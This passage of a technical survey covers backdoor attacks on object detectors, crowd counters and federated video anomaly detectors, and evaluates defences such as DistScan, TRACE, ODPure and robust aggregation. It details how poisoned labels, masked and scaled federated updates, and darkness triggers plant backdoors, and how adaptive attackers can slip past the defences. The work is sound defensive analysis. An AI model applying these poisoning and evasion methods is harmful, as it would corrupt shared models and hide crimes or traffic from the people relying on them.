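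The T-shirt attack is harder to screen for because its training images contain no pasted patch, only a real person without a bounding box. An autoencoder should rebuild such images well, and Liezenga and colleagues do not expect AutoDetect to work on attacks without patches. Checking the labels seems more promising. A defender could run a trusted detector over the training images and review every person it finds who has no box in the labels.

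Liezenga and colleagues also did not train a detector on the images that passed the screening, so their figures don't show whether the poisoned images AutoDetect misses would be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A buyer who has the model but not the training images can search for the trigger, as they can with a classifier. ODSCAN, a 2024 scanner, looks for a small patch that makes the detector commit a chosen mistake, such as labelling cars as people. *OdScan* reports an AUROC above 0.9 on 334 clean and 360 backdoored models.

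A slide presentation of the method, *ODSCAN*, lists several reasons why the search is difficult. COCO has 90 class labels, so there are 8,010 ways to pair a victim class with a different target class. The result also depends on the trigger's shape and pattern. Even clean models have weaknesses that an optimised patch can exploit, so finding such a patch does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

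*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that ODSCAN did much worse in tests by the developers of a rival method. ODSCAN labelled every model as clean when the attack affected the whole scene rather than a particular pair of victim and target classes. Against attacks on individual objects, its AUROC was 0.58. The rival's developers had an interest in this outcome, but they give a plausible explanation: ODSCAN searches for a patch of one solid colour, which doesn't match triggers such as a chessboard or a cartoon bear on a blue shirt.

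### DistScan: comparing class frequencies

The rival method, DistScan, works without any guess about the trigger. It examines a detector's candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression removes any. In a clean detector, the mix of classes among these candidates roughly follows the mix in the training labels. Backdoor training shifts the mix, and the shift remains when the trigger is absent.

The defender runs the model on a few hundred clean images, discards candidates that score below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. Dividing each count by the total gives the predicted shares, P. The numbers of training labels in each class give the reference shares, Q. DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

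JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where the sums run over the classes. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if P and Q have no class in common. A model whose divergence exceeds a threshold counts as backdoored.

The following invented figures show the calculation for a detector with three classes.

| | Car | Bus | Person | Divergence from the training labels |
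|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 60% | 10% | 30% | – |
| Clean detector | 58% | 11% | 31% | 0.0004 |
| Detector poisoned to label other objects as people | 45% | 8% | 47% | 0.022 |

For the poisoned detector, M is 52.5% car, 9% bus and 38.5% person. The two sums are 0.0216 and 0.0228, and the divergence is their average, 0.022. That is about 60 times the clean detector's divergence, so a threshold of 0.005 would separate the two detectors.

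If a detector finds only people, as a pedestrian counter might, the divergence is always 0. Every candidate is a person, so P is 100% whatever the model has learned, and Q is 100% too. M is therefore also 100%, and both logarithms are log₂ 1 = 0. Even if backdoor training halved the number of candidates, dividing by the total would erase the difference. A vehicle counter with one class called "vehicle" has the same problem. A defender could instead compare the number of candidates per image, but the training labels don't provide an expected number.

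The reference shares also have to be accurate. If the supplier planted the backdoor by relabelling cars as people and then counted the altered labels, the reference would already include some of the shift.

#### How well it worked

The evaluation of DistScan covered 288 detectors. For each combination of dataset (VOC or COCO) and architecture (YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN), there were 18 clean models and 18 for each of three attacks that affect the whole scene: Sponge, Blinding and global misclassification. DistScan's accuracy averaged 96.99% across the 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and attack. The lowest was 91.67%, or three errors in 36 models.

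DistScan's developers report a lead of 27.32 percentage points over the best applicable baseline, but only across the six settings with Faster R-CNN, where DistScan averaged 95.83% and the baseline 68.52%. The baseline, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), checks whether a detector's two stages contradict each other. Faster R-CNN proposes regions in one stage and classifies them in the next, while YOLO has only one stage and so cannot have such a conflict.

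The scoring may exaggerate DistScan's lead. Against Sponge, the baseline had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.00, meaning nearly every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. A rule that also flagged unusually low scores would have separated them almost perfectly and reduced the lead to about 11 points.

A buyer also could not have chosen the thresholds behind the 96.99%, because the developers picked each one to give the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. They seem to have done this separately for each attack, since the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models produced one false alarm in the COCO test with Blinding and none in the other two. A buyer could not do the same without knowing which attack to expect.

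The developers also ran a separate test in which they set the threshold using only clean models. This is closer to a real inspection, but the 96.99% does not come from this test. Calibrating this way requires a supply of clean detectors of the same kind. A buyer who had one could install it, so the method suits a testing laboratory better than a single road agency. DistScan's AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the 12 settings.

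Accuracy also depended on other settings. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the score cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95.37% to 67.59%. Using whole random images instead of crops of single objects lowered it to 68.52%. The developers chose both settings after comparing results on the same pool of models, so a new detector might need different ones.

The main test also used unusually destructive attacks, since the developers kept only backdoored models whose mean average precision fell below 5% when the trigger was present. They then tested attacks that create, relabel or hide individual objects, on VOC and with two more architectures. DistScan's average AUROC in these 18 settings was 0.87, higher than ODSCAN's 0.58 and the two-stage method's 0.73. A buyer would still get a fair number of wrong results on the attacks best suited to hiding one person.

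### Flagging suspicious frames

A filter on live frames can work without any information about how the supplier trained the model. The paper that defined the four attacks on boxes also proposed such a filter, Detector Cleanse. It blends pieces of other objects into each predicted box 100 times and measures how uncertain the detector becomes about the class. A real car with bits of dog and chair mixed in should produce some uncertainty. Uncertainty is unusually low for a box that a trigger created, and unusually high for a person carrying a disappearance trigger. Detector Cleanse flags both extremes, but it cannot test a person if the detector draws no box around them.

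The filter's inventors tested it with Faster R-CNN on 500 clean and 500 triggered images. At one setting, it was 91.3% accurate against triggers that create false objects and 88.6% accurate against triggers that make objects disappear, with a reported false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The accuracy, false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 1,000 images. The filter therefore flagged 24 of the 500 clean images, or 4.8%, and missed 90 of the 500 images with a disappearance trigger, or 18%. At that false-alarm rate, a camera recording 25 frames per second would produce 72 false alarms a minute.

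In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Detector Cleanse on three detectors and seven attacks and found an average AUROC of only about 0.64. They propose another filter, TRACE, which combines two checks.

TRACE's first check blends 30 different backgrounds faintly into the frame and records how the detector's confidence in each object changes. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real car falls against some backgrounds and rises against others. Their confidence in a false object created by a trigger stays almost the same. Some real objects with a standard look, such as stop signs, are just as stable, so TRACE excludes them by comparing each stable object with a reference picture of its class.

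The second check looks for people and vehicles that the detector fails to report. TRACE pastes small stop-sign images at many places in the frame. A detector normally finds a stop sign anywhere, but a disappearance trigger also weakens detection nearby, so the detector's confidence in the sign drops there. If the sign completely covers the trigger, the missing person may reappear in the output.

TRACE's AUROC averaged between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. The hardest trigger to detect was a combination of two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, for which AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs, which require about 80 runs of the detector for each frame. At 25 frames per second, one camera would need about 2,000 runs per second.

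With both filters, the operator must also decide what to do with a flagged frame. Discarding it prevents a false count but leaves a gap in the counts, which someone wearing the trigger could cause on purpose. A guard may find the flag more useful than the count, since it is a reason to look at the screen.

### ODPure: cleaning every frame

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to recover the correct boxes instead of discarding the frame. Their method relies on triggers being more fragile than real objects under some kinds of damage. It has three steps:

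1. ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of the frame, using 15 types of damage at three strengths each. The types include noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and heavy compression.
2. A pre-trained image-restoration model repairs each copy. It learned from ordinary photographs, so it tends to redraw a damaged car as a car, but often fails to reproduce a damaged trigger.
3. The detector runs on all 45 repaired copies, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It keeps the box with the highest score from each group of at least ten.

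ODPure groups boxes using a pairwise distance of (1 − overlap) + d, where the overlap is intersection over union and d is the distance between the boxes' centres, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Boxes within 0.5 of each other count as neighbours. If the detector finds a car in 40 copies and a false person in six, ODPure keeps the car and removes the false person. A hidden person is counted again only if the detector finds them in at least ten copies.

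This rule could cause undercounts in crowds, because two people whose boxes overlap by more than about half can end up in one group, which yields a single box. Non-maximum suppression has a similar weakness, and shifting boxes across 45 copies may make the problem worse.

The table shows the results on COCO. The last two columns give mean average precision, first for clean images without ODPure and then for triggered images that have passed through it.

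| Attack | Detector | Attack success before | Attack success after | Precision, clean images | Precision, triggered images after ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 94.6% | 1.5% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 91.9% | 16.3% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 99.9% | 25.4% | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 81.7% | 28.0% | 50.9% | 51.4% |
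| False object | YOLOv5 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 54.4% |
| False object | Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 49.5% |

In the first row, the trigger had lowered YOLOv5's precision to 0.4%, and ODPure restored nearly all of the lost precision. An older cleaning method made for image classifiers reduced attack success almost as much as ODPure did, to 2.8%, but left precision at only 30.6%.

Cleaning works least well against attacks that make objects disappear, about a quarter of which still succeeded. Precision hardly reflects these failures because it covers all 80 COCO classes. YOLOv5 kept a precision of 52.4% even when the trigger hid nearly every object of the target class.

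#### The cost on clean frames

Almost every frame from a real camera is clean, so an operator needs to know how much ODPure lowers accuracy on clean frames. Zeng and colleagues do not report this separately. The closest evidence is in the table, where precision after cleaning differs from the original clean precision by −2.7 to +1.4 points, and by −2.3 to +4.7 points on VOC. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the restoration model also repairs old flaws in the photographs, which would explain the gains. ODPure therefore probably lowers accuracy only slightly on clean frames of an average COCO scene, but these results are weak evidence of its effect on distant pedestrians or packed crowds.

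#### The time per frame

ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a powerful consumer graphics card. Processing live video from one camera at 25 frames per second would require about 375 such cards. With one card, a counter that used only the cleaned frames would miss most passing traffic, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 200 metres in 15 seconds. Zeng and colleagues hope to cut the number of restoration steps by a factor of ten. If the time fell in proportion, each frame would take 1.5 seconds, still nearly 40 times too long for live video.

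An operator could still use ODPure for spot checks by cleaning one stored frame every few minutes and comparing the detector's boxes on it with the live output. This could reveal a trigger that stays in view, such as a sticker on a wall, but would usually miss one carried by someone who walks past in ten seconds.

Using fewer copies might make the method faster. When Zeng and colleagues used one blurred and restored copy instead of 45, the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 30.0% of the time on COCO, compared with 25.4% for the full method. The difference was larger on VOC, with 37.4% for one copy and 20.8% for 45. If running time depends on the number of copies, the single-copy version would take about a third of a second. But they chose the type of blur that worked best against their chessboard trigger, and a defender could not know which type that was.

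### How far to trust the reported gains

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers often test them under easy conditions. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of thumbnail images. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

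Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Defences that worked on small images often failed on ImageNet, where only one kept attack success near zero without ruining accuracy. When they repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. They used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are. All of the experiments used image classifiers, so they give reasons for caution about detectors but don't test detectors directly.

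The detector defences avoid some of these problems. Most of the tests used COCO and VOC, whose photographs are far more realistic than thumbnails. DistScan's 18 models per setting also show chance variation better than a single training run would. ODPure's results include no range over repeated runs, so a difference of a few points between two detectors may be noise.

Results seem to depend on who runs the test, since ODSCAN and Detector Cleanse both did far worse in a competitor's experiments than in their inventors' own. Some comparisons also use results from different tests. Liezenga and colleagues compare AutoDetect's AUROC of 0.965 on COCO with 0.924 for TRACE, but the difference doesn't show that AutoDetect is better, because they copied the TRACE figure from Zhang and colleagues, who used a different patch and checked live images given to a backdoored model.

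#### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against an attacker who controls training and adds a term that makes triggered and clean images score alike. At one strength of this term, TRACE's AUROC against the disappearance attack fell to 0.576, little better than chance, while the trigger, though less reliable, still worked 75.2% of the time. They nevertheless describe TRACE as resistant to such attacks because a stronger term weakens the backdoor.

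Zeng and colleagues changed only the trigger. A plain white patch, which has no fine detail for noise or blur to destroy, survived ODPure much better than the chessboard. Misclassification attacks using the patch still succeeded 62.3% of the time on YOLOv5 with COCO and 72.6% on Faster R-CNN with VOC. They write that ODPure reduced the success of this trigger by more than 60%, but the reductions in their detailed results range from 22% to 56%. A picture of a Poké Ball was easier to remove than the white patch in most tests. They call it a physical-world trigger, but it was pasted into the images with software, not photographed as a real object in the scene.

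Instead of just choosing a plain patch, an attacker who knows about ODPure could probably run triggered training images through its publicly available restoration model and train the detector to respond to whatever remains of the trigger. Against DistScan, an attacker could add a training term that keeps the class mix close to the reference. DistScan's main tests include no such attack, although its threat model gives the attacker control of the training process.

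### Weather triggers and crowd counters

The published tests of these methods mostly use small patches as triggers, along with a few combinations of ordinary objects. None of them covers a density-map counter or a trigger that spreads a rain or snow pattern over the whole frame. The pruning and fine-tuning experiments on counters are therefore still more direct evidence for a buyer of a crowd counter.

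DistScan cannot work on an ordinary density-map counter, which has no classes to compare. AutoDetect might flag training images with a rain overlay, because fine streaks are hard to reconstruct, but it would presumably also flag unaltered photographs of wet streets. TRACE's stop-sign check depends on a difference between the area near the trigger and the rest of the frame, which may not exist when rain covers the whole frame.

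A tester could adapt the stop-sign idea by pasting ten people into a frame and checking whether the count rises by ten. A counter with a manipulation ratio of 0.2 should add only about two. The pasted picture would have to include the rain, because if it covered the rain, the counter might count the ten people correctly and pass the test.

ODPure looks easier to adapt. Its restoration model might remove a rain overlay, and a defender could take the median of the 45 totals instead of grouping boxes. But the model redraws fine detail, and a head in a dense crowd may be only a few pixels wide, so the model could merge heads or add false ones, even in dry weather. A researcher could test this by cleaning frames with and without the overlay, then running both sets through a counter poisoned with the rain pattern and an unpoisoned one.

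## An anomaly detector trained jointly by several agencies

A buyer can at least ask a detector's supplier for the training images, but agencies that train a model together often can't show each other theirs. A video anomaly detector, which flags events such as fights and burglaries, is a natural candidate for joint training. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Multimodal Prompt* that different institutions may hold different types of abnormal video, which privacy rules stop them from sharing. Early work such as *Collaborative Learning of Anomalies with Privacy (CLAP) for Unsupervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) concentrated on accuracy and privacy and left open what a dishonest partner could do.

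### Federated averaging with four agencies

In federated averaging, the standard method, a server sends the current model to every agency. Each agency trains it briefly on its own footage and returns an update, which lists how much each of the model's parameters changed. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model, and starts the next round:

new model = old model + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ,

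where Δₖ is agency k's update, nₖ is the number of videos it holds and n is the total. If four agencies hold 582, 441, 349 and 148 videos, their updates have weights of 38%, 29%, 23% and 10%.

The server cannot check the labels because an update contains only numbers. Training on a burglary labelled "normal" changes the parameters in much the same way as training on any other video. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects participants' privacy. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues note in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that this method reveals only the combined update. The server then cannot inspect any single agency's contribution or trace a bad one.

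### False labels and a doctored update

In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested whether one dishonest agency out of four could make the shared detector classify crimes in low light as normal.

The agency first poisons its own data. It changes the labels of the anomalous videos filmed in low light to "normal", without editing the videos themselves, and trains on them together with the rest of its footage. An annotator working for an honest agency could make the same label changes without touching the software, and a careless one would produce the same false label by overlooking a burglary in a dark scene.

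The agency then manipulates the update, which requires control of its training software. It doubles the learning rate, keeps only the changes to parameters that training has altered least, and multiplies those by 1.5:

Δ* = 1.5 × (M ⊙ Δ).

The mask M is 1 for the parameters it keeps and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Kaur and colleagues tried masks that kept 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the parameters. The idea comes from *Neurotoxin* (2022), an attack on jointly trained text and image models. Honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor, but more slowly in parameters that honest participants rarely change. Placing the backdoor in those parameters made it last two to five times longer in most cases.

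All 20 configurations in *STAIN-FL* combined false labels with a doctored update, so the results don't show how much each contributes. In a large federation, doctoring the update can greatly reduce the number of participants an attacker needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor with 80,000 participants and reached 50% backdoor accuracy by sending doctored updates from 8 of them, compared with the 400 needed when they only poisoned the data.

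When only four participants train a model together, one of them may be able to corrupt it with false data alone. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) had one of four airlines insert an abnormal sensor reading into 30% of its records, label those records healthy, and then train normally. The shared model classified 94.9% of failing engines with that reading as healthy. With six airlines, the rate fell to 45.8%.

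The compromised agency in *STAIN-FL* is the largest of the four, with 582 of the 1,520 training and local test videos. If the server weights updates by number of videos, as is usual, this agency's update has a weight of 38%, and the attacker raises its effective weight to 57% by multiplying the update by 1.5. If the other agencies don't change a parameter, the shared model therefore adopts more than half of the attacker's change to it in a single round. With a hundred agencies of equal size, the same multiplier would give one compromised agency an effective weight of only 1.5%.

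### Darkness as a trigger

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already described backdoors that respond to natural features of a scene, such as a car's racing stripe. Darkness is an even more convenient trigger for a burglar, who can wait for night or break a lamp. The videos in *STAIN-FL* were actually dark, whereas the tests of weather triggers on crowd counters used an image of rain added by software.

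A backdoor triggered by darkness is more convenient for the attacker but gives them less control than one triggered by a cartoon T-shirt, which hides only the wearer. The darkness trigger hides every crime on every dark street, including those the attacker has no interest in hiding. Operators therefore have many more chances to notice missed events, although they may blame the cameras.

Kaur and colleagues also list indoor scenes and crowds as possible triggers, but they tested only the low-light attack. An attack triggered by indoor scenes could have different results, since these scenes are often well lit and an unpoisoned detector might handle them easily.

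### The experiment and its peak results

Kaur and colleagues simulated the agencies by dividing the UCF-Crime dataset among them. It has 950 normal videos and 950 showing 13 kinds of anomaly, which its creators collected from YouTube and LiveLeak, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection* (2020). Kaur and colleagues gave each agency videos of the kinds of incident it might encounter, with some overlap between agencies, and kept 380 videos at the server for testing. A pre-trained network reduced each video to 1,024 numbers, and the agencies trained a model to use these numbers to classify the video as normal or anomalous.

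Training lasted 1,000 rounds, with five runs per configuration. The attack began in round 50 and lasted about 30 rounds, either continuously or intermittently. The server used federated averaging or FedProx, a variant that penalizes each agency's model during training for moving far from the shared model. The table averages the results over the five mask sizes. Peak success is the highest share of low-light anomalies that the model classified as normal.

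| Attack | Method | Peak success | Drop in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | Federated averaging | 56.7% | 1.66% |
| Continuous | Federated averaging | 77.1% | 7.51% |
| Intermittent | FedProx | 54.2% | 1.03% |
| Continuous | FedProx | 72.6% | 4.23% |

Kaur and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it lowers clean accuracy by less than 5%, because clean accuracy already fluctuates by 2% to 3% from round to round. The intermittent attacks easily meet this standard. On 380 test videos, a drop of 1.66 percentage points is about six extra mistakes, and a drop of 7.51 points is about 29.

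FedProx seems to make the continuous attack less damaging, but this depends on the attacker applying FedProx's penalty. Each agency applies the penalty during its local training, and an agency that controls its own training software can leave it out.

The success rates are also based on fairly few videos. Only 190 of the test videos show anomalies, and only the dark ones among them count toward the rates. Kaur and colleagues don't report how many of the 190 are dark.

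### How long the backdoor lasted

*STAIN-FL* reports in its abstract that the intermittent attack's success rate stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended. Elsewhere, the paper gives 250 rounds for one setting. The two figures come from different measures, shown here for federated averaging.

| Parameters kept | Intermittent: rounds at 25% or more | Intermittent: rounds until it settled below 25% | Continuous: rounds at 25% or more | Continuous: rounds until it settled below 25% |
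|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 382 | 250 | 290 | 53 |
| 10% | 387 | 127 | 299 | 81 |
| 15% | 312 | 58 | 307 | 70 |
| 20% | 308 | 55 | 312 | 95 |
| 25% | 293 | 111 | 297 | 110 |
| Average | 336 | 120 | 301 | 82 |

The 336 individual rounds were spread over the 919 that followed the attack, and that count is an average over all five mask sizes. The 250 is the time one mask size took to settle below 25%, while the average time was only 120.

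The top row still looks impossible. If the success rate had stayed below 25% from round 250 onwards, it could not have reached 25% in as many as 382 rounds. The settling time must come from smoothed data, probably an average over about 20 rounds, because the settling time is never below 20. A rate that averages 23% or 24% and typically varies by six points, as it did in this setting, would reach 25% in about two rounds out of five, or roughly the 382 rounds in the table, while its average stayed below 25%.

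Under federated averaging, the intermittent attack hid at least half of the low-light anomalies in only about three of the 919 later rounds, and at least 40% of them in about 15 rounds.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that fades quickly, while intermittent poisoning creates a weaker one that lasts. The results with the 5% mask support this, since the intermittent attack took 250 rounds to settle and the continuous attack took 53. But with masks of 15% and 20%, the continuous attack took longer. It also took longer on average under FedProx, at 136 rounds compared with 119 for the intermittent attack.

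### The missing baseline

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector missed low-light anomalies before the attack. Kaur and colleagues trained it for 49 rounds before the first poisoned update, but they don't give this rate in their text or tables. They also don't report a run without an attack.

The rate is unlikely to be close to zero. *HR-Crime* (2021), a study of the UCF-Crime videos that involve people, found that software tracked body positions less accurately in them than in another collection, partly because their quality and lighting vary. Darkness can also make detectors much less precise even when nobody has attacked them. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested four road anomaly detectors. In severe darkness, the best kept 37% of its normal precision and the worst 28%. But at dusk the best kept 98%, so the loss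 depends heavily on how dark "low light" is.

In all 20 configurations, the success rate reached 25% in 272 to 387 of the later rounds, whether the attack had been continuous or intermittent and whatever the mask size. If the backdoor were still fading, that number would probably vary more with how the attacker had planted it. The simplest explanation is that much of the remaining 20% to 25% is the detector's ordinary miss rate in the dark. A few unpoisoned runs would show whether this is correct.

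Random variation is less likely to explain the peaks. If an unpoisoned detector missed an average of 23% of low-light anomalies, with the same variation of six points, its miss rate in the worst of 30 rounds would be about 35%, well below the 54% to 77% seen during the attacks. The attack evidently works while it is under way, but its effect has not been proven to last for hundreds of rounds.

Studies of other kinds of model provide better evidence that backdoors can last. *SDBA* (2024) tested language models and measured how long each backdoor took to fall to 3% success, a much stricter threshold. A basic attack's backdoor lasted 36 rounds, Neurotoxin's 118 and SDBA's 166. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious participants stopped training an image classifier after 400 rounds, and the backdoor's success rate stayed high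 while only honest participants continued.

### Robust aggregation

Kaur and colleagues tested no defence apart from the 5% limit on lost accuracy. A server that could see individual updates might have caught this attacker with a simple check for zeros, because the mask sets 75% to 95% of the update's entries to exactly zero, which ordinary training would rarely do. The attacker could hide this by replacing the zeros with changes from honest training.

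Robust aggregation is a more general defence, in which the server replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. One such rule, clipping, shrinks any update that exceeds a maximum length. This stops an agency from gaining influence by multiplying its update by a hundred, but it may do little against *STAIN-FL*, whose update is likely to be short because it changes few parameters.

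Median-type rules treat each parameter separately. Suppose three honest agencies change a parameter by −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and the attacker changes it by 0.90. With equal weights, the average is 0.23. The median is 0.015, halfway between the two middle values. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is also 0.015. Mitra and colleagues note that the two rules always give the same result with four participants and one value cut from each end.

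Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours, then adopts only the update with the smallest total. With four agencies and one suspected attacker, it counts only the nearest neighbour. Mitra and colleagues tested these rules on the engine backdoor. The last column gives the error in predicting an engine's remaining life when nobody attacks.

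| Rule | Backdoor success, four airlines | Backdoor success, six airlines | Error without an attack, four airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 94.9% | 45.8% | 16.6 flight cycles |
| Trimmed mean | 49.8% | 18.2% | 16.7 |
| Median | 49.8% | 11.6% | 16.7 |
| Krum | 6.4% | 3.4% | 18.7 |

Krum did best, but its mathematical guarantee against one attacker requires at least five participants. It also learns from only one participant per round. Under some of the other attacks that Mitra and colleagues tried, it selected an honest airline with a poorly fitting model in one run out of five, and the error rose to about 41 cycles.

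Attacks closer to *STAIN-FL* have beaten some of these rules. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested Neurotoxin on an image classifier with one attacker among the ten participants in each round. The attack still succeeded 94.4% of the time against a trimmed mean. This is surprising, because a large change to a parameter that others leave alone should be easy to trim. Perhaps the attacker's changes were small enough to stay within the range of honest participants' changes and added up over many rounds.

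Natural triggers are also hard to defend against. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used image editing to add realistic sunglasses to faces and a small blue cap above stop signs. Their backdoors kept high success rates against four defences: a trimmed mean, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and two newer methods. They warn that tests with artificial patches can make a defence look stronger than it is.

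### Honest agencies as outliers

Robust rules depend on honest updates resembling each other. According to *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), median, trimmed-mean and Krum-type rules rely heavily on participants having similar data. But agencies join a federation partly because their data differ.

Suppose three honest agencies change a parameter by −0.25, 0.05 and 0.30 because the first films shops, the second roads and the third car parks at night. If an attacker sends 0.25, that becomes one of the two middle values. The median is then 0.15, although the honest average is 0.03, and a trimmed mean discards the two most distinctive honest values. If the agency with the car parks has most of the correctly labelled night crimes, its update would do the most to counteract the backdoor but would also be among the most likely to look suspicious.

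Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point, has a similar weakness. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that it can give biased results and fail when participants' data differ strongly and many updates are outliers.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences wrongly flag honest participants. Twenty participants with differing data, four of them malicious, jointly trained image classifiers. FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise, stopped the backdoors but flagged about 32% of honest participants, while another defence, Snowball, flagged 88%. The paper's own method examines only the layers where updates disagree most and gives flagged participants a second check. It flagged between 1% and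 9% of honest participants and kept attack success at about 2% or less.

A defence that rejects few honest updates on average can still be unfair to particular participants. Subramanian and colleagues' defence, FedMAST, combines several measurements of each update with the participant's history. It reduced Neurotoxin's success rate to 1.1%. Across six attacks, it rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five groups of data. In a federation of four agencies, repeatedly rejecting one honest agency's updates would remove between a tenth and a third of the videos.

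Other tests of defences on differing data have had mixed results. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), one to four malicious participants out of 20 were enough to defeat each single defence, while combinations of defences withstood eight. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) retested several defences on models that detect network intrusions. The defences helped against weak triggers, but with strong ones the backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time whatever the defence. None of these tests used surveillance video, and most had at least ten updates to compare in each round. Four updates may be too few to show what a normal one looks like.

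### Testing the shared model in the dark

The agencies can also test the shared model directly, even under secure aggregation. The server in *STAIN-FL* already holds 380 labelled videos and could report accuracy separately for dark and bright scenes. Each agency could do the same with its own footage every few rounds, without revealing any of it.

An agency that tests the model on 30 dark anomalies should expect about six misses at the ordinary miss rate of 20%. At the intermittent attack's peak of 56.7%, it would see about 17 and could return to an earlier version of the model. The agencies would have to repeat the test for indoor scenes, crowds and any other condition an attacker might choose. They would also need many more videos to detect a faint remnant of a backdoor, because a miss rate of 23% would add only about one miss in 30.

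## Effects of false vehicle counts on traffic signals

A false vehicle count can change how long drivers wait at a red light without anyone making a decision in between. The harm depends on how the signal controller uses the count, so the same error may have little effect at one junction and cause a long queue at another.

### From a count to a green light

Traffic engineers divide the movements at a junction into phases, such as "northbound, straight on" or "eastbound, turning left". *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual US layout, which has eight phases. Each phase has a minimum and a maximum green time, a yellow time, and a short red period that lets the junction clear before the next phase starts. A controller that responds to traffic chooses a green time between the minimum and maximum,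 and the hardware enforces those limits.

Many signals repeat a fixed-time plan that engineers calculate from earlier counts, so they don't respond to current traffic. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) reports that 90% of US signals use such plans, but the figure comes from a 2008 manual. A false count affects these signals only if somebody uses it to calculate the next plan.

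False counts mainly cause delay, which is the time a trip takes minus the time it would take at the speed limit without stopping. They cannot directly cause a collision by giving crossing streams of traffic a green light at once. Monitoring units in the signal cabinet prevent this and also stop false data from changing the minimum and maximum green times (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020, *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*).

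Some collision risk remains. The control software that Chen and colleagues studied skips a phase if no vehicle has requested it. If a poisoned detector missed the only car on a side street at night, the driver could wait at the red light indefinitely and might drive through it. Missing one car in a queue of 20 would hardly matter, so a trigger that hides a single vehicle is most dangerous when traffic is light.

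### How long could a queue get?

In the rain experiment on the TRANCOS traffic images, the poisoned counter reported 39% of the true number of vehicles. To see how this could affect a queue, suppose 20 vehicles arrive in one lane during each signal cycle and each needs two seconds of green. The controller allows two seconds for every vehicle the camera reports. With an accurate count, the light stays green for 40 seconds and the lane empties.

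Now assume that the trigger is always present and the ratio is always exactly 0.39, although in the experiment this was an average over many images. The camera reports 7.8 of the first 20 vehicles, the light stays green for 15.6 seconds, and about 12 vehicles remain. Another 20 then join them. If Q is the queue when the light turns green, the queue one cycle later is

Q − 0.39Q + 20 = 0.61Q + 20.

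| Cycle | Vehicles waiting | Reported count | Green time | Vehicles left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.8 | 15.6 s | 12.2 |
| 2 | 32.2 | 12.6 | 25.1 s | 19.6 |
| 3 | 39.6 | 15.5 | 30.9 s | 24.2 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 18.3 | 36.6 s | 28.6 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 19.9 | 39.7 s | 31.1 |
| Limit | 51.3 | 20 | 40 s | 31.3 |

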